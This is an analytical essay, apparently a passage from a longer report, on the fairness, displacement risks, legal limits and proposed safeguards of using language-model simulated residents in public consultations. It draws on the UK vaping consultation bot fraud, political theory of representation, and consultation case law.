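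The simulated pass holders' remaining objection is that they don't trust the discount to arrive. "Show me the enrollment form," one of them replies. This is a good concern to check with real residents. The agency could respond by changing the plan so that every pass holder is enrolled automatically, or it could keep the plan and describe the discount more reassuringly. The second response fits the article's closing advice better, which is to find out which argument "actually moves the population".

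Preparing for questions is fine. Residents are entitled to an official who knows whether an ambulance will fit, and Synthetic Users insists that the exercise does not replace the meeting. The exercise does harm when an official uses it only to practise talking about a problem they could have fixed. This temptation isn't confined to vendors' examples, since one designer who tried *StreetDesignAI* said it had left them better prepared to defend a design.

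Rehearsing a counter-argument on simulated residents may not even work. Jang and colleagues' simulated Koreans changed sides almost as often when they heard only their own earlier words as when they heard other people's arguments. A rise from 31% to 44% might therefore have appeared even if the official had shown the simulated commuters nothing. A test would at least need a second group that never sees the counter-argument, and it would still show only what persuades the model.

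### Fake residents in a real consultation

The UK government has already received fake consultation responses on a large scale, though it did not create them itself. In October 2023 it opened a consultation on raising the age of sale for tobacco and restricting vapes. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports 118,756 responses, of which officials judged 90,835 (76%) to be fraudulent submissions by automated programs. That left 27,921 responses to analyse.

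Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath investigated the episode for *Tobacco Control* in 2026, using the published reports and a freedom of information request. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) describes their study in detail. All but two of the 90,835 responses answered only three questions, and more than 99.9% of those disagreed with restrictions on disposable vapes. If officials had accepted every response as genuine, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, although 79.6% of the valid responses supported them. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls this the first documented case of large-scale automated interference in a formal public health consultation.

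Maani and Gilmore could not say who was responsible, though the size and consistency of the effort suggested a coordinated campaign. They also could not check the department's classification, because the department refused to release the underlying technical data. Some press reports, including *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (Bowthorpe, 2026), described the bots as AI, but the study does not identify the technology they used, and a simple script can tick boxes without AI.

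This was fraud by outsiders posing as the public, whereas in a simulated first round the council creates the voices itself, knows they are invented and has no reason to count them. The fraud did not displace anyone, because officials removed the fake responses and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead. If they had not noticed, the count would have included more than three fake responses for every genuine one.

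The bots sent no written answers, so they could corrupt the count but not the arguments that officials read in the comments. A language model could corrupt the arguments too, because it can write a different, believable objection for every invented resident.

The council's own simulated text could therefore get into the consultation record by accident. UK officials caught the bots because their data did not fit the route a person takes through the form, and because many identical responses came quickly from a few internet addresses. Joan's reply would show neither of these signs. If somebody copied it into the folder of residents' letters, a tool such as PlanAI would summarise it with the rest, and a later reader could not tell that Joan does not exist. A note at the top of the original file would not help, because it would not be copied with the reply. The council should label every simulated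 entry individually, store these entries apart from the consultation responses, and leave them out of every total.

The vaping consultation also shows how a public body can report one group's views separately. It required respondents to declare any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 did. The government summarised their views under each question and stated that it had not considered them when deciding its policy. A council could also report its simulated concerns separately, but it should leave the personas out of the percentages, whereas the vaping consultation's percentages included the industry respondents.

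Poor labelling could also hurt real residents by making their letters look suspicious. An article in *The Critic* describes a European Commission consultation in which many people objected to a proposal that would make vaping more expensive. After allegations that bots were involved, one commentator suggested that the Commission disregard the results. Journalists at a harm reduction website then published an analysis of the responses, which found no sign of bots. *The Critic* and the website both have views on vaping, so their accounts may not settle the question. But if a council has ever mixed invented residents with real ones, anyone who dislikes the outcome of its next consultation can claim that it did so again.

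### People who would not have come anyway

Defenders of simulation can answer that most affected people take no part in consultation, so simulated voices would displace few real ones. The figures support this. About one registered voter in a thousand spoke at a California council meeting in a given year. The UK's vaping consultation was largely about protecting children, yet only 248 of its 27,025 individual respondents (under 1%) were aged 13 to 17, an age group that makes up nearly 6% of the population. A simulated teenager who explained why a sweet-flavoured vape appeals to her would not have taken a real teenager's place.

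She would not have brought any real teenagers in, either. Officials with a page of simulated teenage opinion might well feel less need to visit a school, so simulations could also displace people the council would otherwise have sought out. Staying away is not a permanent trait. Sanchez thinks it quite possible that the people who voted on data centres resembled their communities more closely than the people who speak at public hearings do. Many of those voters had probably never been to a hearing, but they turned out when they could decide something.

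A short list might also free staff time for the people planners usually miss. The clinic's receptionist can correct eight concerns in a few minutes, and staff who spend less time drafting questions could spend more time at the school gate. But simulated lists often aren't short, and managers would have to let staff keep the hours they save. PlanAI saved hours of summarising, but the account of that trial does not show that anyone spent them talking to residents. A council that wants this benefit should schedule the visits before it runs the simulation.

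The most persuasive reply is that a simulation can show planners whom they have forgotten. Reading about Joan's taxi, for example, might prompt someone to go to the clinic and ask how patients travel. There is some evidence that simulations help people notice who is missing, but not yet that anyone then goes to speak to them. The stadium simulation prompted officials to point out whom it had left out, and invented business owners led students at the MIT assembly to ask about small businesses. But the students put their questions to a panel of experts, and nobody in that trial went to find a shopkeeper or a maintenance worker. Planners will recruit the missing people only if they treat a simulated voice as a sign that someone is missing, because if they treat it as that person's contribution, they will think the gap has been filled.

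### What would show displacement

A council can find out whether any of this is happening by keeping records that start before it adopts a simulation:

| What to record | What would suggest displacement |
|---|---|
| Money and staff hours spent on engagement, leaving out the simulation | A larger fall than at similar councils |
| How many people took part, and who they were | Fewer people from the groups that the personas portrayed |
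| When residents first saw the plan, and when officials made the main decisions | More decisions made before any resident saw the plan |
| The reply to each real objection | More replies of "already considered" that do not address the new point |
| Each change to the plan, and who prompted it | More rebuttals drafted and fewer changes made after real objections |

Comparing a council's engagement budget before and after it starts using simulations could mislead, because councils cut these budgets for many reasons. Suppose a council spent £40,000 a year on engagement before using simulations and £30,000 afterwards, while similar councils without simulations went from £40,000 to £34,000. The council would probably have cut £6,000 anyway, so the simulations might explain the other £4,000. This estimate assumes that spending at all the councils would otherwise have followed the same trend, which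 would not hold if the council bought the simulation because it was already planning cuts. Researchers would therefore learn more if several councils agreed to start using simulations at different, randomly chosen times.

Attendance is harder to interpret than money. If fewer people come to the meeting about Chapel Street, they may have given up on a council that consults a computer first. The OECD's surveys suggest that people who feel unheard tend to have lower trust. Or the council may have already added a bench and resolved the concern about ambulances, so residents have less to complain about. The council could phone some of the people who stayed away and ask why. It could also check whether real residents' objections still change its plans as often as they used to, because many people can attend without having any influence.

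## Is it fair for a model to speak for absent people?

Suppose the council displaces nobody, its staff still visit the clinic, and Joan's points about Chapel Street turn out to be right. Some people would still object because no patient asked a language model to speak for her. A more accurate model would not answer this objection, because it is about who is entitled to speak for whom.

### What makes someone a representative

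To represent people is to make them present when they are not literally there, according to the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Representation* sets out the four views of representation that she identified. Joan does badly on all of them:

| View | What makes someone a representative | Joan |
|---|---|---|
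| Formalistic | People authorise her and can hold her to account | No patient chose her, and none can dismiss her |
| Descriptive | She resembles the people she represents | She matches a census cell, but a model invented the rest |
| Symbolic | They accept her as standing for them | No patient has heard of her |
| Substantive | She acts in their interests and responds to their wishes | She cannot act, and planners decide what happens to her reply |

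A better model could make Joan more like a real patient, but that would help only with the descriptive test. Pitkin thought that representing someone takes more than imitating them, and a simulated citizen can only imitate. She imagines standing in for a man called Jones at a financial conference because he is bad with figures. Asking what Jones would do doesn't help, since he would panic and probably decide badly. Pitkin writes that "acting for another is not acting on the stage", so his representative has to serve his wishes or his interests.

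The encyclopedia describes two meanings of accountability that the political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes: explaining what you did and why, and facing a penalty for doing it badly. A model can seem to offer the first, because it will write a reason when anyone asks why Joan objects. But that reason is more invented text, and reading it gives patients no way to penalize Joan. Only the officials who wrote her persona and chose to use her reply can answer for what she says, so they should put forward her concerns in the council's name.

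### Deferring to people who do not exist

The philosopher Cristina Lafont opposes reforms that let a small group decide while everyone else goes along with the result. Her main target is citizens' assemblies with the power to make binding decisions, but much of her argument applies to simulations too. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020), she defines blind deference as deferring to someone when you have no reason to expect their decisions to match those you would make if you had the relevant information.

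Lafont starts from the fact that political decisions bind people who disagree with them. Scientists can ignore a long-disproved view, but a council can't ignore residents' mistaken views, because residents must obey its rules and have an equal right to shape them. Public debate therefore has to address people's actual views, "however wrongheaded they may seem to those who disagree with them". If a shopkeeper believes that the council wants to close Chapel Street to drive him out of business, the council owes him an answer even if he is wrong. Answering a simulated shopkeeper doesn't meet that obligation, because the decision doesn't bind the simulation.

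She also rejects the idea that members of an assembly can stand for other people just by being like them. This could work only if everyone agreed. One patient at the clinic may have bad knees and want her taxi to reach the door, while another has asthma and wants the traffic gone. Nobody can be like both of them. Simulated groups also tend to contain fewer such differences. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports that groups of AI agents had about a third of the diversity of perspectives found in human assemblies.

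Lafont accepts shortcuts that help citizens make up their own minds, as newspapers do, and rejects those that bypass citizens. On her account, a list of possible concerns that residents read and argue with should be acceptable. The list would become an anti-democratic shortcut if the council told residents it didn't need to ask them because it had already asked the personas.

Under her definition, deference isn't blind if you have some reason to expect agreement, even if you turn out to be mistaken. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) discusses digital twins, models built to represent the political preferences of one real citizen. A woman who had checked that her twin usually gave her own answers would have a reason to trust it, and a well-designed system would let her correct it or switch it off. Nobody can do this for Joan, an invented pensioner, so a twin has a better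 claim to speak for someone, though it may sound more alarming.

Consent alone would not satisfy Lafont, though. She points out that people who hand every decision to a dictator do not live in a democracy just because they could take the power back.

### Being present without being heard

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young criticizes a common ideal of public debate in *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000). Under this ideal, citizens must set aside their local loyalties and group ties to join the discussion, and look for what they have in common. Simulated citizens come uncomfortably close to that ideal. Joan and Daniel, for example, both began by seeing the good in a scheme that would make their lives harder.

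The same book distinguishes external exclusion, which keeps people out of the discussion, from internal exclusion, in which people take part but others ignore, dismiss or patronise what they say. Simulation doesn't bring any patients into the discussion, although planners usually propose it as a remedy for external exclusion.

It might even increase internal exclusion. By the time a real patient comes to a meeting, the officials will have read Joan's version of the patient's complaint, which is polite, brief and fair to the parents. The patient may be angry, and may want to talk first about the bus service the council cut three years ago. The officials could easily find her unreasonable compared with Joan. Nobody has tested whether officials react this way, but a more accurate list of concerns would not prevent it.

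Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, is less interested in how people talk than in whether they have any power. Drawing on American anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes, she ranked eight kinds of participation by how far citizens could determine the result:

| Rungs | Arnstein's description |
|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation, 2. Therapy | Non-participation |
| 3. Informing, 4. Consultation, 5. Placation | Tokenism |
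| 6. Partnership, 7. Delegated power, 8. Citizen control | Citizen power |

A simulation on its own has no place on Arnstein's ladder of participation, because no citizen takes part. If a council presented it as participation, it would most resemble manipulation, the bottom rung. Arnstein's examples there include neighbourhood councils with no real function, which agencies used to "prove" that ordinary people were involved. If residents check the simulated concerns, the process becomes consultation, but that is only the fourth rung, and Arnstein calls it a "window-dressing ritual" when officials offer nothing more. She warns that participation without power lets officials claim that "all sides were considered". A long list of simulated objections would make that claim easier to support.

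Her example from Denver is more encouraging. Planners there saw that local shopkeepers overcharged poor residents, and concluded that the residents needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shops also gave credit and advice, and were often the only place nearby to cash a welfare cheque. The planners and residents then agreed to set up credit institutions instead of the education programme. The planners had guessed wrongly about people unlike themselves, as a model might, but the guess did little harm because residents could overrule it.

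Real residents can also refuse to cooperate, whereas simulated residents will answer a badly designed question as often as anyone asks it. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials asked about 300 mostly hostile residents to vote by a show of hands on whether they favoured things like a health clinic. An observer thought this was "a little like asking who favors motherhood". This meeting and a long history of similar ones led residents to demand control of the programme.

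### Who says what a community would accept

In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) worry about what they call representational authority, which arises when an institution uses a model to claim that a person or community would accept something. They do not object to simulating people as such. In their main example, a mental health clinic builds a model of a patient called Diego and tests treatments on it. Diego says that involving his family would harm him, but the model predicts that it would help. The clinic, which owns the model, then has to decide whether to rely on Diego's account or the model's prediction.

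A council would be in a similar position if a real patient said the walk was fine and Joan said it was too far, or the reverse. Officials chose Joan's age, wrote the question she answered and could run her again if they disliked the reply. So any authority her answer carries belongs to the council, or to the company that sold it the software. Resistance is often what officials most need to hear in a consultation, and Bonagiri and colleagues think the danger is greater when an institution prefers simulation because real participation would be slower, costlier or "more resistant".

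Their second concern is consent. They use "shadow twin" for a model of someone's thinking that others build without that person's knowledge or meaningful consent. Joan is not modelled on any particular person, and a planner would not need permission to read the public writing about arthritis that her model learned from, so the objection is fairly weak in her case.

The objection is much stronger for Daniel, who is based on a real father who told the council about his drive to the nursery. He agreed to an interview, but that doesn't mean he agreed to have a machine add invented opinions to what he said. The council changed his name, but neighbours may easily recognise a warehouse worker with one child at the school and another at that nursery. He could then appear to be on record as wanting the street open for most of the day. The council should have asked him first and shown him what "Daniel"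 said.

Another risk, according to *The Empty Chair*, is that participants who think a persona's contributions are poor may come to see the viewpoint itself more negatively. Suppose Joan complains about her taxi and a councillor knows that no taxi approaches from the north. He might then take the next patient's complaint about the walk less seriously, even though it has nothing to do with taxis. The trial did not measure whether this happens.

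People may believe a good portrayal even when it is wrong. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) had models play real politicians. Some of the models' arguments sounded plausible and drew on true details of a politician's life, but supported a position the politician had not taken. Politicians' voting records expose such mistakes, but a clinic patient usually has no public record to check.

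### When a concern is only a question

A model can raise a candidate concern without speaking for anyone. Asking "Is there anywhere to sit between the planters and the clinic?" makes no claim about what patients think. Nobody has to defer to the question, and a receptionist can answer it by looking out of the window. If the list consists of such questions and residents actually get to answer them, most objections from theories of representation no longer apply.

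Flechtner similarly accepts language models as tools that extend human reasoning, but not as participants whose contributions carry weight of their own. He lists the Empty Chair trial among projects that implicitly treat models as participants. That seems harsh, since the students judged each suggestion for themselves and dropped most of them. But a group could start treating a model as a participant without noticing, for instance by keeping a suggestion because "the maintenance worker" had made it.

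Whether this is fair depends on how the council uses the list of simulated concerns. If planners move the planters before any resident has seen the list, they have treated a question for residents as if residents had already answered it. They make the same mistake, less visibly, if they take the absence of a concern as evidence that residents have none. For example, if no persona mentions bin lorries, an official might tell councillors that waste collection "raised no concerns". The council would then be claiming that residents accept the effect on waste collection, although nobody had asked them about it.

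Choosing the questions is also a form of power, even when each question is innocent. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds. Most of them didn't know what else was possible, and assumed that a modest request was more likely to succeed. She suggests they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was an option. Every entry on the Chapel Street list is about the closure, so residents aren't asked whether they would rather have the money spent on the buses. Calling the entries questions doesn't solve this problem, which is another reason to let residents raise their own concerns first.

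The reply fails completely once the council quotes a persona in a report. Imagine that the report on Chapel Street includes this line:

> "It's too far with my knees." Joan, 74, retired school cook

A model wrote this quotation, but readers will assume that a woman said it, meant it and could be asked more about it. Bonagiri and colleagues call the general problem a source gap, in which the people who receive a statement cannot tell whether it came from a person or a model. Adding "simulated resident" after her name would correct the factual error, but the line would still invite sympathy for pain that nobody has felt. A councillor who later learned how the council had produced it might also doubt the real quotations.

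### Points or people

The council can present the same concern with more or less of a person attached:

| Form | Example | What a reader will take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare point | There is nowhere to sit between the planters and the clinic. | This is a fact to check |
| Circumstance | The walk may be too far for someone with bad knees. | Some people may be in this position |
| Persona | Joan, 74, says it is too far with her knees. | An elderly patient has complained |

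Edmund Burke's view of political representation offers a precedent for raising concerns without attributing them to particular people. Pitkin explains that Burke, an eighteenth-century politician, thought representation meant representing interests, which he believed had an "objective, impersonal, unattached reality". On this view, someone could speak up for the interest in having a seat near the clinic without claiming to speak for any particular patient.

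The same precedent shows the problem with bare points. If interests exist independently of what people say, an educated official can claim to find them without asking anybody, and Pitkin calls one strand of Burke's thought elitist. A list of bare points can also sound like established findings. "There is nowhere to sit" sounds like the result of a site survey, but a model wrote it without seeing the street. Bare points therefore need labels as much as Joan's replies do.

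Personas have one advantage, which is that they remind planners that somebody has to walk the distance, although one student in the Empty Chair trial wanted to do without them. Describing only a circumstance keeps most of this benefit. The planner still knows whose situation to think about and whom to look for, without any pretence that such a person has spoken. The council should therefore keep personas out of the list and anything else that residents, councillors or journalists will read.

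Some concerns lose their meaning when they are reduced to a bare point. A resident who says "You promised us a crossing in 2019 and we're still waiting" is complaining about something the council did. The bare point would be "Some residents may distrust the council", which could be said of any street in the country. If a persona makes the complaint instead, it accuses the council of breaking a promise that the council may never have made. Only a real resident can make this kind of complaint, and the council should not try to simulate it.

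### Officials, consultants and advocates guess too

Planners and their consultants guessed what absent people thought long before language models existed. Charities and campaign groups routinely speak for people who never elected them. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* notes that when unelected representatives create their own constituency, neither prior authorisation nor later accountability through elections constrains them. If a lack of authorisation were enough to rule out Joan, it would also rule out many disability charities.

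A charity is still answerable in ways that a model is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes several checks that do not depend on elections. Funders can withdraw their money, similar organisations can criticise the work, and a bad reputation can limit what a group can do. If a charity wrongly told the council that wheelchair users were happy with the planters, its members could complain, resign or speak to a newspaper. The charity can also ask its members before it replies, and protest if the council misquotes it. Joan can do neither. The company that supplies the model might lose the council's business, but the patients are not its customers.

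Models also make guesses look like evidence. A consultant who suspects that patients will dislike the walk will usually write "patients may dislike the walk", which readers will understand as an opinion. A model asked to play a patient writes in the first person, with details such as bad knees and a taxi fare, and can do this for 60 people in a morning. Summaries of real comments raise a similar problem. The planning blogger catwithhat, in *Participation*, points out that human analysts also decide what counts as a theme and what to leave out. But AI does this at a speed and scale that make the political choices harder to see.

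In some respects, a model may speak for absent people better than human representatives do. A consultant may hesitate to criticise a plan when its author is paying them, and a campaign group may exaggerate because it needs members. A model has no contract to renew, and planners can tell it to attack their own scheme. If the council keeps the instructions and replies, it can let outsiders inspect how the model arrived at each objection, which is rarely possible with an official's hunch.

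Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, explores a more ambitious version of this argument. A language model has no inherited wealth, race or childhood of its own, but it has learned from the words of people in many different positions. He asks whether it might therefore offer a "view from everywhere", less tied to self-interest than any one person's. He adds that a model's answers also reflect the texts and training that its developers chose, and that one moderate answer can hide real disagreement among several groups. Having no stake in the outcome is useful in a judge, but it makes a model poorly suited to speak for a patient, who is asked because she has a stake.

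Fairness also depends on who can use the model. Catwithhat warns that developers and public bodies can use AI to anticipate objections and strengthen their arguments, while residents mostly get a chatbot. The council could reduce this imbalance by publishing its briefing, instructions and full list of concerns before the consultation opens. The Chapel Street shopkeepers could then run the same exercise with their own briefing and ask the council about any concerns its list had missed.

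## What does the law require, and what safeguards are proposed?

A council that published its briefing, instructions and full list of simulated concerns would probably be doing more than the law requires. Consultation law is older than language models, and no court seems to have ruled on simulated citizens. But courts have often ruled on whom a public body must hear, when, and what it must tell them. Those rulings settle much of what a council can and can't use a simulated first round for.

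### The English rules

English law does not impose a general duty on public bodies to consult people before doing something that affects them. When a duty exists, it usually comes from a statute, and sometimes from a promise or a settled practice. If a council has always written to residents before closing a road, the residents may be entitled to expect a letter before the next closure.

Where a duty exists, judges apply four tests called the Gunning principles, after a 1985 case about school closures in Brent, London. The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014) endorsed them. A simulated round could help a council with some of them and get it into trouble with all four:

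| Principle | How a simulated round could help | How it could cause a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Consult while the proposal is still at a formative stage | Planners find obvious faults before they commit themselves | Planners revise, cost and defend the draft before any resident sees it |
| Give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently | The list shows what the leaflet leaves out | The leaflet hides the real reason for a change, which was a persona's reply |
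| Allow adequate time | It doesn't | The council shortens the consultation because it thinks it knows the answers |
| Take the responses conscientiously into account | Staff have already looked into the common points | Staff mistake new points for old ones |

The Moseley case shows how strictly judges can apply the second principle. Central government had cut councils' funding for council tax relief by about 10%. Haringey council, in north London, proposed to pass the shortfall on to working-age claimants, and delivered a letter and questionnaire to 36,000 households. Both documents implied that claimants had to lose money. Haringey could instead have raised council tax, cut services or used its reserves, and 58% of English councils absorbed at least part of the shortfall. The court found the consultation unlawful because Haringey had not mentioned these alternatives or explained why it had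 rejected them.

Haringey argued that the alternatives were obvious. Of 1,287 responses, at least ten suggested cutting services and at least 11 suggested raising council tax. Lord Wilson, who gave the leading judgment, thought such tiny numbers were arguably evidence that the alternatives were not obvious. The questionnaire had probably steered people away from such answers. A Chapel Street list containing only concerns about planters could mislead residents in the same way if the council had not yet decided whether to close the street.

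A simulated round could not itself fulfil a duty like Haringey's, which was to consult "persons" likely to have an interest in the scheme, because simulated citizens such as Joan are not persons and have no interests. Lord Wilson also gave three purposes for consultation: it leads to better decisions, it spares people a sense of injustice, and it reflects a democratic principle. A simulation might serve the first purpose, but it cannot help a patient who feels that nobody asked her.

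Whether the council must disclose the simulation is less clear. The UK Supreme Court quoted with approval an earlier ruling that a public body need not disclose all its advice, and a list of simulated concerns looks much like internal advice. But the same ruling requires the body to tell people "exactly why" it is considering the proposal. Suppose planners had considered closing Chapel Street only during school hours, but dropped the idea because most personas disliked it. Residents might well need to know about that option and why planners rejected it. The council would then have to explain that it had relied on the reactions of simulated residents, or find a better reason.

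The law already specifies whom a council must consult about some concerns. English regulations on traffic orders require a council to consult the ambulance service about a closure likely to affect ambulances. The council should therefore have consulted the service whether or not Joan and Daniel mentioned emergency vehicles.

Legal remedies come late, however. Haringey's scheme took effect in April 2013, and the judgment came in October 2014. The court thought it disproportionate to order a new consultation on a scheme that had run for so long, so Ms Moseley won little more than a declaration in her favour.

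### Environmental decisions in Europe

The Aarhus Convention, a treaty that binds the European Union, the UK and most other European countries, sets firmer rules for environmental decisions. Its text (FCDO, 2005) defines "the public" as natural or legal persons (human beings and bodies such as companies) and their associations and groups, so a language model is not a member of the public. Article 6 covers large projects such as power stations and motorways, and others that may significantly affect the environment, so it would probably not apply to some planters on Chapel Street.

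Article 6 requires early participation, "when all options are open". *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004-2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) collects the main findings of the committee, which hears complaints that countries have broken the treaty. In a Lithuanian case, the authorities could still legally have chosen to bury a power line, but their decree was titled "overhead power line" and their brochures described only an overhead one. The committee found a breach because people must also be able to see that the options are open. A leaflet announcing that a scheme had "already been tested on 500 simulated residents" could similarly give the impression that the options were closed.

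Authorities may still favour one option and argue for it. They may also encourage developers to talk to people before applying for a permit, but the committee treats such talks as an addition to the formal procedure. A simulated round and the residents' check could likewise only be additions.

The treaty is stricter about disclosure than English common law. An authority must let the public see all the information it holds when participation begins that is relevant to the decision. It would probably try to use the exceptions for unfinished material and internal communications, but its case would be weak if the simulation had changed the design.

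The committee's findings on how to handle comments would also make it risky to reply that the council has "already considered" a point. Schneider and Andrusevych report that an authority may not restrict comments to "reasoned" ones or give some people's comments less weight. The officials who make the decision must receive the comments in full, not just a summary. They may group similar comments in a table, but must explain how they dealt with each one and, if they rejected it, why. For example, an ambulance driver who complained about unlocking planters would be entitled to an answer on that point.

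### Rulemaking in the United States

The Administrative Procedure Act requires US federal agencies to give "interested persons" a chance to submit written data, views or arguments on a proposed rule. Simulated comments cannot replace this. But the formal right to comment begins only when the agency publishes the proposal, and nothing in the Act stops it from running a simulation before then. Under English law, people should be able to comment while the proposal is still being developed.

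Courts have long expected agencies to publish the technical studies behind a rule so that people can criticise them. An agency that used simulated truck drivers to predict how many real drivers would obey a new rule should expect to disclose the method. If it used them only to think of questions, it could more easily keep the simulation private. The agency must respond to significant comments from real people, whatever the simulation produced.

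US courts are reluctant to find that an agency had already made up its mind. Opponents generally have to show that an official's mind was unalterably closed, and rebuttals prepared before the consultation would seldom prove that.

### Indigenous peoples

Duties to consult Indigenous peoples leave the least room for simulation. In Canada, the duty arises when the government knows that an Aboriginal right or title may exist and is considering something that could harm it. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Haida Nation* (2004) that the government may delegate parts of the process to a company but remains responsible for the consultation.

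In 2018 Canada's Federal Court of Appeal quashed the approval of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline expansion, partly because of how officials had consulted First Nations. The officials had met with First Nations and accurately recorded their concerns, but they had mostly acted as note-takers, and the law required a dialogue with someone who could respond. A list of concerns predicted by a model would fall much further short of that requirement, because it would not even record what people had said.

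The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which is not a treaty, says that states should consult Indigenous peoples through their own representative institutions and seek their free, prior and informed consent. A persona chosen by officials bypasses those institutions. A simulation like the one Rountree and Gastil imagine in New Zealand could help an official prepare to meet Māori representatives, but a government that opened the meeting with a list of their supposed grievances would seem to have spoken for them.

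### Fewer duties at the early stage

Until 24 July 2026, developers of nationally significant infrastructure in England, such as large power stations and reservoirs, had to consult local people before applying for permission. The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 repealed this requirement, which was one of England's main duties to consult early (law firm BCLP, *The end of statutory pre-application consultation and other DCO regime changes*, 2026).

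The government based its case on delays. A ministerial statement of April 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Nationally Significant Infrastructure Projects Regime* (2025), says that projects took an average of 4.2 years to win consent in 2021, up from 2.6 in 2012. The period before an application grew from three years for the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant to seven for Sizewell C, and the statement attributes this to uncertainty about how much consultation the law required. The UK government's *Streamlining infrastructure planning implementation plan* says that preparing an application now takes two years instead of one.

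The UK government said in a press release on the Act that it expects the change, along with other reforms, to speed up projects by 12 months on average. According to Homebuilding & Renovating's *Mandatory planning consultations scrapped for major energy infrastructure*, ministers also hope to save the industry £1 billion, while critics say communities will feel unable to make their voices heard.

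The new official guidance still strongly recommends early consultation, but it also says that the adequacy of any consultation will play no part in assessing an application (BCLP, *New guidance to support DCO reforms*, 2026). Developers must still publicise their plans and notify the authorities, and residents can still object once the formal examination begins. BCLP says the Gunning principles remain good law and expects litigation over how they fit with the guidance.

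So a developer could now run a simulated round, skip the residents' check and submit an application without breaking any duty to consult at that stage. The change makes simulation more tempting and gives developers more freedom to ignore the safeguards. A simulation might also do some good, since a developer who would otherwise have spoken to nobody may at least read a list of likely objections. By contrast, the Welsh Government's *Pre-application consultation guidance* (2026), published in March, tells developers of significant infrastructure how to consult before applying.

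In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. In 2025 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the government-wide rules for these studies, which had required agencies to seek comments on a draft. Several agencies then made seeking those comments optional. The Act itself still requires an agency to ask for public comment earlier, when it announces that it will prepare a full environmental impact statement.

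### Three preconditions for simulating people

The law barely addresses these simulations, so researchers have proposed rules. The most demanding are in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, by Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) of the University of California, Berkeley. Their proposals respond to two dangers. A simulation may be wrong in ways that nobody can check, because it predicts events that may never happen. A simulation may also be accurate but used for a bad purpose. For example, a model of how immigrants respond to public services could help a government improve those services or find the most effective way to deport people.

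Luo and colleagues' first precondition is that policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. They argue that better data would not be enough to fix these simulations, because the historical records used as a benchmark are partly products of discrimination. Once a flawed result enters an official file, later officials may use it as a baseline. Luo and colleagues would therefore give such a simulation no significant role unless its makers have validated it against what the community reports, calibrated it on data gathered with the community's participation, and disclosed which differences within the group it cannot capture. They say makers who can't meet these conditions should leave the group out of the simulation and state the omission prominently.

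The second proposed safeguard is that a population should be simulated only with its participation. Affected people should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model. If the model and the community disagree, that should count as a failure of the model. People should then get the results in plain language and a formal chance to contest how officials interpret them.

This standard is much stricter than the residents' check. Luo and colleagues say that asking a community to review a simulation after it has run is participation in form only. The council would therefore fail the standard even if it asked every patient at the clinic to correct Joan's concerns, because it had already decided to create Joan and chosen what to ask her.

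Their third precondition is accountability. The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it. Whoever commissioned it should not control the validation, and people affected by the decision need a way to challenge the simulation's use. Luo and colleagues point out that anti-discrimination law generally requires a traceable decision by an identifiable person or body. An undisclosed design choice inside a model does not meet that requirement.

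To make this practical, they ask developers to publish "simulation development and deployment reports". These would cover who built the simulation, whom they consulted, how they validated it, who should interpret the results, and where it has succeeded or failed in use. Developers would update the report with each new use. This would be particularly useful for software that many councils buy, because a town considering it could read what went wrong in the last town that used it.

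### What this would cost

Meeting these demands could easily take as much time as consulting people. Suppose the Chapel Street simulation takes one day of staff time. The council then holds three meetings with patients, parents and shopkeepers, to design the simulation, validate it and contest the results. Somebody at the first meeting would probably mention that there is nowhere to sit. Each meeting takes two days to organise and run, and an outside reviewer needs another two. The total is nine days, enough for 18 half-day visits to the clinic and the school gate.

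One decent reply is that a city could spread the cost over dozens of schemes, just as Park and colleagues' long interviews make sense only if many studies reuse them. Another is that Luo and colleagues are writing about "societal-scale" simulations that predict how populations behave. A list of questions about one street is far more modest, so it seems reasonable to require fewer safeguards. These would be one patient and one opponent of the scheme to help choose the personas, a named official who answers for the list, and a published way to complain about it.

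But the objection also counts against simulation, because if the method saves money only when the council skips these steps, much of the saving comes from not involving people.

### Rules for simulated voters

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) sets conditions for political parties that want to simulate focus groups, the small discussions in which parties listen to voters. The conditions concern what the party wants to learn, how much harm a wrong answer would do, and how well the simulated voters are grounded in data about real ones.

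If a party wants to see how people work out their views together, only a human group will do, however low the stakes. Simulation may help with narrower tasks, such as comparing several versions of a message or seeing how an attack might play. The more serious the use, the closer the simulation must be to real people:

| Use of the result | Least that the party should rely on |
|---|---|
| Internal learning | Personas invented by a model, or built on data |
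| Limited decisions that the party can reverse | Personas built on data, with a check by real people to correct them |
| Costly or far-reaching decisions, such as paid advertising | Personas that real people have corrected, plus evidence from human groups or experiments before the party acts |

The paper's worked example is stricter than this. In it, a party uses simulated swing voters to narrow down three messages, then holds three focus groups with real people before investing in any of them. The participants find the simulated voters' preferred message hard to believe, for reasons the simulated voters had not given, and the party chooses a different one. The example is invented, so it does not show whether the rule works in practice.

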